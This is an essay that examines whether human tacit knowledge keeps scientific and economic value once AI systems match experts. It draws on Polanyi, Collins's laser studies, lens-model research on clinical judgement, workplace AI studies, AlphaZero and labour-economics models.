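# The Value of Human Tacit Knowledge When AI Matches or Exceeds Experts

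## Tacit knowledge and the two arguments about its value

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, gave the idea its modern form in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The later book starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The opposite is codified knowledge, which has been recorded so that others can use it without the person who holds it. A bread recipe codifies some of what a baker knows but leaves out most of the baker's feel for dough.

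Much of what surgeons, engineers and laboratory scientists know is tacit. For a long time this helped their incomes, because nobody could learn it from a book and newcomers needed years beside a practitioner to acquire it. AI systems now do some of the same work as well as practitioners, or better. One common argument is that the practitioners' knowledge therefore loses its value. Another is that AI systems never acquire the unwritten part of a skill, so the people who have it stay ahead. Both arguments depend on what is tacit and on what "value" and "as well as" mean.

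### Knowing without being able to tell

Polanyi wrote in 1958 that a skilled performer follows rules that are "not known as such to the person following them" (quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). Crafts also have written rules, which Polanyi called maxims. He thought they could guide only someone who already had practical knowledge of the craft.

Four years later, Polanyi (1962) explained in *Tacit Knowing* why skilled people cannot state the rules they follow. He argued that in any skilled act, a person attends to one thing while relying on many others. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he loses the stroke. Polanyi called awareness of the ball focal and awareness of the bat subsidiary. The details of a skill function only while they remain subsidiary, so a performer who inspects them disrupts the skill he is trying to describe.

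Polanyi also gave examples from outside sport. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the list useless to a medical student who had not learnt to apply it at the bedside. Insect taxonomists, with some 800,000 known species to tell apart, needed many years of professional practice. He wrote that both doctors and taxonomists acquire much diagnostic knowledge "that they could not learn from books".

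Polanyi considered two objections that also matter for machines. The first is that motion studies can break a skill down into its movements, which seems to make it explicit. He accepted this, but replied that the swimmer could swim before anyone had studied the strokes, and that a pupil who has learnt every fragment must still find the knack of coordinating them. The second is that people teach skills, so perhaps they do convey the knowledge after all. Polanyi answered that the pupil's own intelligent effort fills the gap between the instruction and the act, and that the pupil thereby discovers something the teacher could not tell. Knowledge can therefore pass from one person to another without being put into words, though this leaves open whether the learner has to be a person.

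He also described an experiment by the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and two colleagues, whose subjects learnt to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The subjects could not have explained their method however they were questioned, but the experimenters observed the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times. An instrument may therefore be able to record what a person cannot tell.

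### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learnt to build a new device, the TEA laser, and concluded that the process was more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. Much later, he decided that his own writings had conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates them by what keeps the knowledge unspoken.

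Relational tacit knowledge is, in Collins's words, "tacit for no deep reason". It stays tacit because the holder is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to know. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another in person was relational. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle, the example in Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book on the subject. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to sense what other road users expect.

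The differences matter because each kind presents learners with a different obstacle. Relational knowledge only needs to be recorded, and someone can codify a piece of it by asking the right question or filming the workshop. Collins thinks science can in principle explain somatic knowledge too, but an explanation of balance does not give anyone the ability to ride a bicycle, and the learner may still need a body or something that functions like one. He sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and a learner may have to belong to the community. He grants, however, that a scientific explanation of social life could turn up tomorrow.

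Language models complicate the idea of collective tacit knowledge. The rules of language are a standard example of it, yet models learn to write fluently from a community's texts without having lived among its members. Communities may leave more of this knowledge in their texts than Collins supposed, or fluent writing may require less of it than it seemed to.

Collins insists that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, so whole occupations should not be sorted into one kind or another. Baking is an example. In 1985 the Japanese electronics firm Matsushita, now Panasonic, was developing a home bread machine but could not mechanise the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials the engineers had a prototype that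 did the same, partly because they had added ribs inside the dough case. The machine reproduced a bodily skill, but only after a person had learnt it by imitation and put the crucial movement into words. Writing about master bakers generally, Collins agrees that machines can take over a great deal of the work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a finished loaf may be and still be acceptable, which he counts as collective knowledge.

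### Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform without being able to state the rules. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer must know and specify. Someone can list the steps for payroll, but not for persuading a client or clearing a cluttered table. Autor argues that computers therefore took over routine clerical and production work, while managers and professionals at the top of the pay scale and many manual workers at the bottom kept their tasks.

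Programmers' need for explicit rules protected skilled workers. A system that learns from examples doesn't need such rules. Its developers supply inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its own outputs fit. Nobody states the rule, and often nobody can work it out from the system afterwards. Polanyi described human learning in much the same way. In a 1958 passage that Gulick quotes in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he wrote that an apprentice who watches and copies a master absorbs the craft's rules without noticing, even rules that the master follows but could not state.

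The early successes of this approach came where the examples were complete. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had trained on records of past games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The record of a Go game contains every move. Hospital notes are less complete, because doctors choose what to write and may leave out the patient's colour and hesitation. The quality of a record can matter a great deal, as in Polanyi's story of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated when he saw photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking. Learning from examples can get round Polanyi's paradox where the examples capture the skill, and researchers have to find out by trial how much of a given skill they capture.

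### Value to whom, and for what

A claim that AI will make expertise worthless can mean that people will stop using the knowledge, that the market will stop paying for it, or that the payment will go to someone other than the person who has it. The bread machine is an example of the third. Each machine kneaded with the baker's twist, and customers paid for it as part of the price, but the money went to Matsushita. Expertise capture is the process by which an organisation absorbs a worker's judgement into AI resources that it controls, which can leave the worker with nothing to sell even though the knowledge is as useful as ever.

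Autor (2024), *How AI Could Help Rebuild the Middle Class*, argues that expertise earns a premium if it is necessary for achieving some objective and relatively scarce. Lecture slides by Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), *Expertise*, add that the objective must have market value. The slides open with two American occupations that prevent collisions. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year, and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. The controller's expertise is scarcer, since most adults could help children cross a road after a little instruction but very few could guide aircraft.

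Neither condition depends on whether the knowledge is tacit. Tacit knowledge earned a premium because it was slow to acquire and hard to copy, and so stayed scarce. A machine that supplies the same performance cheaply could end that scarcity even if nobody had been able to write the knowledge down. Autor and Thompson (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Beyond Job Displacement*. In one of the two broad futures they describe, cheaper and more capable machines strip human expertise of its economic value. In the other, new kinds of expertise arise that people today have not imagined, and the hard part is moving workers from old work to new.

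Scientific value is separate from pay. A person's knowledge has scientific value if it contributes to a discovery, or to someone's understanding, that would otherwise be missing. The test is whether the result would still have come if the expert were gone but the AI and everyone else were still at work. Polanyi thought discovery "an extremely delicate and personal art" that precepts could do little to assist, which would make research one of the last areas where tacit knowledge still matters. A discovery can also be made without anyone understanding it. A machine might find a correct proof that no mathematician can follow, and a person who then made sense of it would contribute understanding even though the theorem was already settled.

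### What it means for AI to match an expert

An AI system matches an expert on a test if it scores as well on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Tests are cheap to run, and their results are easy to compare. But whoever wrote the questions has usually done part of the expert's work by deciding which facts are relevant and putting them into words. Polanyi's medical student, who knows the symptoms but cannot yet find them in a patient, would do well on many tests.

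To match experts on a task in the field, a system must also produce equally good results in real conditions, with incomplete information, on the cases that turn up. It may have to obtain the facts as well as reason about them, and if the task is physical, someone or something has to carry it out.

A whole job is broader still. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, all of which someone or something must perform. A system can match the expert on most of these tasks and leave some that still need a person. They argue that the effect on pay depends on whether the remaining tasks require more expertise or less. Jobs also include making and keeping promises to other people and answering for the result when something goes wrong, which ordinary tests don't measure.

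### The argument from records

The case that the value disappears runs as follows.

1. Experts leave records of their work: notes, code, corrections, drawings, film.
2. Models that train on enough of these records learn to do what the experts do, including things the experts cannot explain.
3. The models then match experts on the work that buyers pay for, in the conditions where buyers need it.
4. Running another copy of a model costs little, so the performance stops being scarce.
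5. No buyer pays an expert more than it would cost to get equal work elsewhere.

Therefore the expert's marginal value falls towards the machine's cost.

An expert's marginal value is what the expert adds when the AI is already available. Suppose a correct reading of a scan is worth $100 to a clinic. With no machine, a radiologist adds up to $100 per scan. Once a machine gives readings of the same quality for $2, replacing the machine with the radiologist saves the clinic only $2, so it will pay the radiologist at most $2 per scan. If the radiologist's readings are worth $5 more than the machine's, the clinic will pay up to $7. If the radiologist checks the machine's readings and raises their value by $5 on average, the clinic will pay up to $5 for the checking. The two arguments differ largely on the size of these gains, which could be zero, or negative if the checker makes good readings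 worse.

Experts plainly leave records in some trades, but in others this is doubtful. An inventory of what a trade writes down or films would settle most of the question. Experiments that train systems on such records and then look for the unstated part of the skill are evidence on whether models learn it. The claim that models match experts on paid work is the one most often supported by test scores instead of direct evidence. Trials under working conditions are better evidence for it, and evidence about whole jobs is better still.

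Even when copies are cheap, regulation or a shortage of computing power can keep a performance scarce after a machine has mastered it. Prices, employment and wages in the occupations concerned show whether scarcity has ended. The last premise depends on buyers regarding human and machine work as equal and wanting one or the other. Some patients may want a human doctor regardless of error rates. An expert may also complement the machine, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. In that case, the relevant studies compare the machine alone with the machine and expert together.

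### The argument from unwritten skill

The opposing case starts from what the records leave out.

1. Part of an expert's skill is tacit, held in the body or in the practice of a community.
2. That part leaves no trace in text, or too faint a trace to learn from.
3. A model has no other way to acquire it.
4. Work that buyers or scientists value depends on it.
5. Few people have it.

Therefore the expert keeps an advantage over the model, and can earn from it or contribute to science through it.

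A recent version comes from Rousse and Scapini (2026), a philosopher and a practitioner, in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. They build on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's skill model, in which novices follow explicit rules and experts, after years of repeated situations, see what to do without deliberating. They write that an expert can explain a judgement, but the explanation only approximates the experience behind it. They expect expertise to move from doing the work to directing and checking machines that do it. Their main case is an accountant they call Maya, who builds revenue dashboards with code from ChatGPT that she could not write herself. She catches its errors, such as totals for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days, by comparing them with accounts she knows well. This single anonymised case, from a consulting engagement that one of the pair led, illustrates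 the idea more than it supports it. Maya's checks also rest largely on existing reports, which another machine could in principle consult.

The psychologist Fernand Gobet disputes the underlying Dreyfus model of expertise, which he thinks badly underrates analysis. He holds that experts rely on discrete knowledge structures, which let them recognise patterns quickly and guide a selective search through what could happen next. Rousse and Scapini think the model can be defended against his criticism. The dispute bears on how much of a skill cannot be put into words, because discrete structures and search look easier to reproduce in a machine than a feel for situations does. The evidence for this comes from psychological studies of experts at work.

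Researchers can test whether the tacit part of a skill leaves a trace in text by studying learners. The text held enough of the skill if beginners with a good written source, or with an AI system trained on such sources, perform a physical procedure as well as trained people do, but not if they fail at steps that trained people find easy. Such trials provide less evidence about video, sensor readings or records of corrections, which may hold what text lacks, as the amplified muscle currents did in Hefferline's experiment.

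The argument holds only if a model has no other way to acquire the skill. A system can learn by trial and error, in a simulation or through a robot, and develop a skill that no human record contains. It also need not develop the same skill a human has. A buyer who wants a scan read correctly can use a machine that relies on features no radiologist uses. Evidence that text omits some knowledge therefore does not show that machines lack it or need it.

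Detailed studies of particular discoveries, and of jobs where AI already does most of the tasks, show whether valued work depends on tacit knowledge. The scarcity of that knowledge is harder to forecast, because AI may change the supply of experts as well as the demand for them. Rousse and Scapini worry that AI is eroding the junior jobs in which people used to acquire judgement. If so, today's experts could have fewer and fewer successors, making their judgement scarcer, and perhaps better paid, for as long as they keep working.

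## Whether unwritten skill can be learned from records

The argument from unwritten skill relies on the assumption that the tacit part of a skill leaves no usable trace in the records a model learns from. The best-known evidence for this comes from physics laboratories in the early 1970s, where scientists who had the published papers describing a device still could not build it.

### The laser that nobody copied from print

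The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, and other laboratories set out to build their own. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later members of the North American laboratories the technique came from.

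Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate and gave up.

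Laboratories left out some of the knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what the visitors had failed to ask about, and Collins suspected an unspoken rule that visitors could remember what they saw but not photograph it. In other cases the hosts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this machining impossible, and Collins thought that better co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths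 of aluminium banister rail.

Collins and Thorne (2026) describe another detail of the same laser in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The circuit diagram showed a lead running from a capacitor the size of a car battery to the top electrode. Newcomers naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead long, and the laser failed. People who had learnt from a group with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. The short lead had low inductance, meaning it did little to hold back a sudden pulse of current. Builders could copy this arrangement without knowing that inductance mattered. Physicists later worked out the reason and wrote it down.

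This was relational knowledge. A photograph would have captured the capacitor's position, though the learner would still have had to realise that it was worth copying. The study therefore shows that papers were a poor record of a new technique, but it is weaker evidence about what a fuller record could have taught. Collins also picked a new experimental field because its tacit knowledge would be easy to see, and he called it untypical for that reason.

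Collins and Thorne's conclusion holds up better. Any particular piece of relational knowledge can become explicit, but new inventions keep creating more of it, so people at the frontier always know things that are not yet in the literature. A system that learns from print therefore falls behind them with each new technique. Experts' knowledge would keep its scientific value during that delay, and how much it is worth depends on how quickly the written account follows.

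### Experts who could not state their rules

Programmers who wanted to automate expert work in the 1980s interviewed experts rather than waiting for them to write down what they knew. These programmers, who called themselves knowledge engineers, used the interviews to collect if-then rules for expert systems, programs that applied the rules to the facts of a case. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, had several hundred rules. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its customers' computer orders, grew from several hundred rules to several thousand.

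Both programs worked well, so specialists could state a good deal of what they knew. But the interviews were slow, and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, considered them its main bottleneck. A specialist would give a rule, meet a case where he would not follow it, and add an exception, and the exceptions piled up. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought the interviews pushed experts back to rules they had learnt as beginners and no longer used.

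In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, produced two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They based one on consulting a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from cases of plants with known diagnoses. The program's rules diagnosed new plants more accurately, so the cases contained useful information that they had not gotten from the pathologist.

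### The objection today

A simple and still common version of the objection is that AI can use tacit knowledge only after somebody has put it into words. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* takes this view, citing a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people into work. The features that the reviewers could measure explained about 30% of the variation in results, and the commentary suggests that practitioners' unwritten know-how explains part of the rest. That may be true, but measurement error and unrecorded features would also leave variation unexplained. The soybean program is also a counterexample to the objection, because it learnt from diagnoses without needing explanations of them.

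Rousse and Scapini give a better example of knowledge that escapes the record. An experienced nurse notices a shift in a patient's breathing, colour or mood, often before the monitors register anything. A model trained on the monitor readings will not learn what she noticed, although one trained on video might. They also say that AI systems cannot teach a newcomer which projects are worth undertaking or how to take responsibility for mistakes. They treat responsibility as something like a promise by whoever delivers a piece of software to fix it if it fails. Such a promise is a commitment, not knowledge that a record could contain or omit. Buyers may well pay for it, but it does not limit what a machine can learn.

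Collins and Thorne make the most developed case that some unwritten skill can't be learned from records. Some years ago Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, who argued that the standard design of their detectors could not work. One praised it as professionally done, but none chose to study it further, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the style was wrong. Collins counts this kind of judgment as collective tacit knowledge, which physicists pick up over years of conversation in small, closed groups. Language models learn mainly from writing and don't take part in those conversations.

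Collins and Thorne accept, however, that a model might arrive at similar standards from written sources alone, though they doubt that physicists would trust statistical standards, which would also shut out every radical idea. They also accept that models could learn from speech, but they worry that nobody would control which speech the models learned from, whereas scientists control who takes part in their discussions. A laboratory that recorded its own meetings would avoid much of that problem.

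In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment that set the Monty Hall puzzle after an apocalypse. In the usual puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two a goat each. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. All 20 models they asked recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers they analysed raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat. They conclude that models reproduce what people have written about familiar problems, and seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more.

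This is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Collins and Thorne began with 14 human replies and set aside four, two of them because they gave no reasons, and the models they tested are now more than a year and a half old. They also predicted that models would soon handle the puzzle because its publication would add it to the record. If models later succeed, the cause could therefore be either the published puzzle or better reasoning. Telling the two apart would require a steady supply of unpublished puzzles.

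Some philosophers think a model can have tacit knowledge without sitting in on conversations. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire it in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. In this sense, roughly, a system knows a rule tacitly if something inside it makes it behave as the rule requires, whether or not it can state the rule. This standard is weaker than Collins's, and meeting it doesn't show how much of a given expert's skill a model can pick up. Psychologists found a way to measure that decades before language models existed.

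### Copying a judge without knowing the rules

Suppose a psychologist asks a judge to rate several hundred cases. Each case is described by the same few numbers, called cues, such as a patient's test scores or an applicant's grades. The psychologist then fits a linear formula, a weighted sum of the cues, that predicts the judge's ratings as closely as possible. This formula is a model of the judge, and the psychologist built it without asking how the judge decides or using any information about which ratings were right.

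The lens model, a framework from judgement research, describes when such a formula will be more accurate than the judge. It breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's ratings and what turned out to be true, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The other terms are also correlations.

- **Re** measures how well the best possible linear formula predicts the truth from the cues. It is a property of the task.
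- **Rs** measures how well the best linear formula predicts the judge's ratings from the cues. A judge who rates similar cases differently on different days has a low Rs.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues about the right weights.
- **C** is the correlation between the part of the truth and the part of the judge's ratings that the two formulas leave unexplained. It is high if the judge has valid insight that no weighted sum of the cues contains.

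Tacit skill can appear in G or C. A judge may weigh the cues well without being able to name the weights, and the formula copies all of this skill, which appears in G. The formula misses the skill in C, which comes from noticing a telling combination of cues or something that is not among the cues.

The formula applies the judge's weights the same way to every case, so its accuracy is G·Re. For a judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44, while the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. To match the formula, the judge needs the second term of the equation to add 0.19. The two square roots in that term multiply to 0.51, so C would have to be about 0.37. A more consistent judge, with Rs = 0.95, would need a C of only about 0.14.

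The equation also shows where a modern system could improve on the old formulas. A neural network can learn informative combinations of cues that a linear formula, which is limited to weighted sums, leaves in C. But the network still cannot learn to respond to something the record leaves out, such as the patient's colour, which the nurse glimpsed.

### Clinicians and the formulas made from them

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics and already had clear diagnoses. The task looked hard for a formula because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on subtle patterns among the scales that adding up scores would miss.

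Goldberg built a linear model of each clinician. In 86% of cases the model agreed with the actual diagnoses better than the clinician it came from, and no clinician beat his or her model by a sizeable margin. The models also did well on patients they had not seen. When Goldberg built each one from only a tenth of the cases, about 86 patients, and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still won. He ranked the different sources of prediction by their correlation with the true diagnosis:

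| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best possible linear formula | 0.46 |
| Simple formula using five scales | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

The typical clinician had a little insight that the model missed. Goldberg measured this insight, C, at 0.08, and his other figures imply that the clinician needed about 0.13 to match the model. But the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings was slightly better than the model built from it, because averaging had already removed most of the individual inconsistency that gives a model its advantage.

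The gap between the model of the clinician (0.31) and the simple formula (0.44) matters more for the value of expertise than the gap between the clinician and the model. A model of a clinician copies the clinician's mistaken weights along with the good ones. The simple formula, which Goldberg had derived in earlier work, added three scales and subtracted two, and it was more accurate. If a record includes what happened to each patient, learning from those outcomes works better than copying the expert.

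Most of the long debate over clinical and statistical prediction concerns formulas of this kind, fitted to outcomes. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people. Grove and colleagues later analysed 136 medical and psychological studies and found that formulas were typically at least as accurate as people. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) summarises both reviews and adds an analysis of 35 studies that, like Goldberg's, modelled the judges. The models did better overall, usually by less than 0.1, but some judges beat their models. Ten clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from their responses to inkblots did so by about 0.15, but five students given the same task did so by 0.19, so clinical experience does not explain the advantage.

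Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the models' advantage over the judges they were modeled on depended on whether those judges were experts or novices. If experts had much insight that a weighted sum could not capture, the advantage should have been noticeably smaller for experts.

In all these studies, somebody had already chosen and measured the cues. Goldberg thought that where outcomes were known, people should look for new cues and better ways of combining them. Experts are still useful for that work, though it takes fewer people than rating every patient does.

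### Text as a trace of practice

A language model trains by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. It can better predict how a doctor's case report continues if it represents what a doctor would conclude from the findings so far, even if the report never gives the reasoning. People also mention things in passing that no manual includes, such as which bolt always sticks.

AI can learn relational knowledge from text once someone has written it down. It can also learn some collective knowledge, such as how members of a profession write to each other, because the writing itself follows the community's conventions. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says the new systems have the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. AI can learn little somatic knowledge from text. Learning from text also depends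 on practitioners writing honestly and including the details that matter, and the early TEA laser papers failed on both counts.

### Logs of decisions

A log needs to show what the expert faced and did, but it does not have to explain anything. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a case in which a log held almost all of this information. A software company gave an AI assistant to its customer-support staff in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet. The study covered more than 5,000 people who answered customers by text chat. The assistant had learnt from past conversations, in particular those of successful workers, and suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore.

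Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains went mostly to new and less skilled workers, who became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

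One would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on the best workers' habits, since those workers had little to gain from their own methods. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe it as the spread of tacit conversational patterns to the rest of the workforce. The study measured workers together with the assistant, so it does not show that the assistant could have done the job alone. Some of what the assistant passed on may also have been ordinary facts about the software that new workers had not yet learnt. Even so, the best workers' skill reached their colleagues without anyone having to interview them.

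Ekelhart and colleagues trace how one decision could pass through such a system. A support worker rejects the assistant's reply to a customer in financial difficulty and writes a different one that grants an approved exception. The system logs both replies, and a quality team reviews the worker's version and stores it as an approved example, which the assistant can look up when a similar customer writes in. Developers can also use the two replies as a pair, one better and one worse, to adjust the model itself, and the adjustment may carry over to a later assistant. The worker never states a rule about hardship. Someone could find and delete the stored example, but the adjustment exists only as a small change in the model's internal numbers.

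Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used another kind of record, editors' decisions, to train models in research taste. They defined this as the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but tested only the judgement of ideas. They reduced articles from eight fields of social science to short pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The models had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

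The best small model trained on 4,479 earlier management pitches, each labelled with the right tier, classified 59.2% of 120 new pitches correctly. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, with about three ratings per pitch, got 41.6% right. Eleven leading general-purpose models from early 2026, given instructions based on experts' criteria, averaged 31.1%. Across the eight fields, the best trained model in each scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Training one of the small commercial models cost about $10 per field.

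The comparison with the general-purpose models resembled the soybean experiment in that examples of the decisions helped a great deal, while a written account of the criteria barely helped. Training a model to reason step by step also worked less well than training it directly on the decisions. Gong and colleagues regard this kind of judgement as collective tacit knowledge, which no single editor could fully state. Their result is good evidence that a model can learn some collective knowledge from records.

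The result is weaker evidence that the models judge ideas better than editors do. The models, unlike the editors, had seen thousands of labelled examples of what they were predicting. The tier also reflects the methods and results that the pitch left out. Most importantly, the label records what a field chose to publish, which is an imperfect guide to which ideas were good. A model that has learnt a field's habits has also learnt its fashions, and Collins and Thorne's complaint about statistical standards fully applies. One of the physicists who ignored the fringe paper mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". A model trained on past acceptances runs that risk on every pitch, as does an editor. Testing whether such models choose better research problems would require carrying out the chosen work.

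From logs, a model can learn relational knowledge that its holders did not know they had, and collective knowledge to the extent that a community's decisions express it. It can learn somatic knowledge only from logs that record movement, such as demonstrations for robots. The logs must include what the expert was responding to, and they are much more useful if they also show how each case turned out, so that developers know whose decisions to copy.

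### Expert ratings

Where no log exists, developers can create one by having a model produce two or more answers to the same question and asking experts which is best. A second model learns to predict the experts' choices, and the developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Experts can choose between answers without being able to say what makes one good, so the method suits knowledge that people recognise but cannot state. A master baker, for example, could not write down how imperfect an acceptable loaf may be, but could sort a hundred loaves into acceptable and unacceptable.

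Under the lens model, a model of many raters smooths out their inconsistency, as Goldberg's models did, but keeps any mistake that most of them share. Gong and colleagues also suspect that training on human preferences makes models too agreeable and too lenient to be good critics.

Smoothing out the inconsistency can take many ratings. Agreement among the editors and junior researchers who judged the management pitches was only 0.03 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Peer reviewers generally agree more, at 0.17 in an analysis of 48 studies, but that is still low. Gong and colleagues argue that decades of editorial decisions combine thousands of such judgements into a usable signal. A company that has to buy its ratings from experts doesn't have that history.

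Ratings can capture collective knowledge if the raters belong to the community that holds it, and relational knowledge if the answers they compare happen to involve it. Raters can judge a performance of a somatic skill, but something must first be able to perform it. The method needs experts who agree at least a little and who can recognise good work from what they are shown.

### Trial and error

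A system can also learn a skill without any expert. DeepMind's AlphaGo first trained on records of human games, but AlphaZero, which the company introduced in 2017, started from only the rules and played against itself in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. At first its moves were random. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search through possible continuations improved on those estimates. After each game, training adjusted the network to better match the search's choice of moves and the game's result. Within a day of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was beating the strongest existing program in each game.

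AlphaZero had no access to human chess games and did not need them. It either found for itself what chess masters know but cannot say, or did without it. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can win at games with fixed rules, where a machine can practise far more than any person. They also accept that machines can succeed in what they call hypernormal science, fields such as molecular biology where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles.

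The method needs a result that a computer can measure and a practical way to make an enormous number of attempts. Computer programs meet both conditions when there are tests to run them against, and so do mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. Somatic skill qualifies if a simulation is accurate enough, since a simulated robot can fall over a million times and learn its own way to balance without learning from a cyclist. Relational knowledge matters less here, because a system that can try every position for the capacitor does not need to be told where it goes. This depends on being able to run enough trials, which was much harder with a real laser in 1971, when each failure could set the builders back by months.

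Collective knowledge is the hardest to learn by trial and error, because success depends on whether other people accept the result. A loaf is good enough if customers and bakers think so, and their standards shift. Researchers have tried to find a number that can stand in for acceptance. Gong and colleagues describe work by Tong and colleagues, who trained a model in scientific taste by rewarding it according to how often other scientists had cited a paper. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. A system that practises against such a measure gets better at scoring well on it, and only a member of the community can notice when a high score no longer reflects what the community wants.

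## Economic models of expertise when machines can do the task

When a machine learns part of an expert's work, the expert's pay depends on which part is left and on how many other people could do it. Economists have published several models of this since 2025. Their forecasts differ widely, mostly because the models make different assumptions about what machines can't do.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

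Autor and Thompson begin with two American clerical jobs. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand, while inventory clerks computed prices and compiled lists of stock. Computers took over much of this routine work in both jobs. Earlier theories predicted similar consequences for the two, because they looked at how much of a job machines could do. In fact the jobs went opposite ways between 1980 and 2018 (wages are hourly and adjusted for inflation):

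| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Wage, 1980 | Wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that computers left accounting clerks and inventory clerks with different kinds of work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that call for specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the most skilled parts of their job and kept counting, weighing and stocking.

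Autor and Thompson's formal model has three main assumptions. Workers differ in expertise, and each can do every task up to their own level but none above it. Workers must do all the tasks in their job that machines don't do. Every job includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines cannot.

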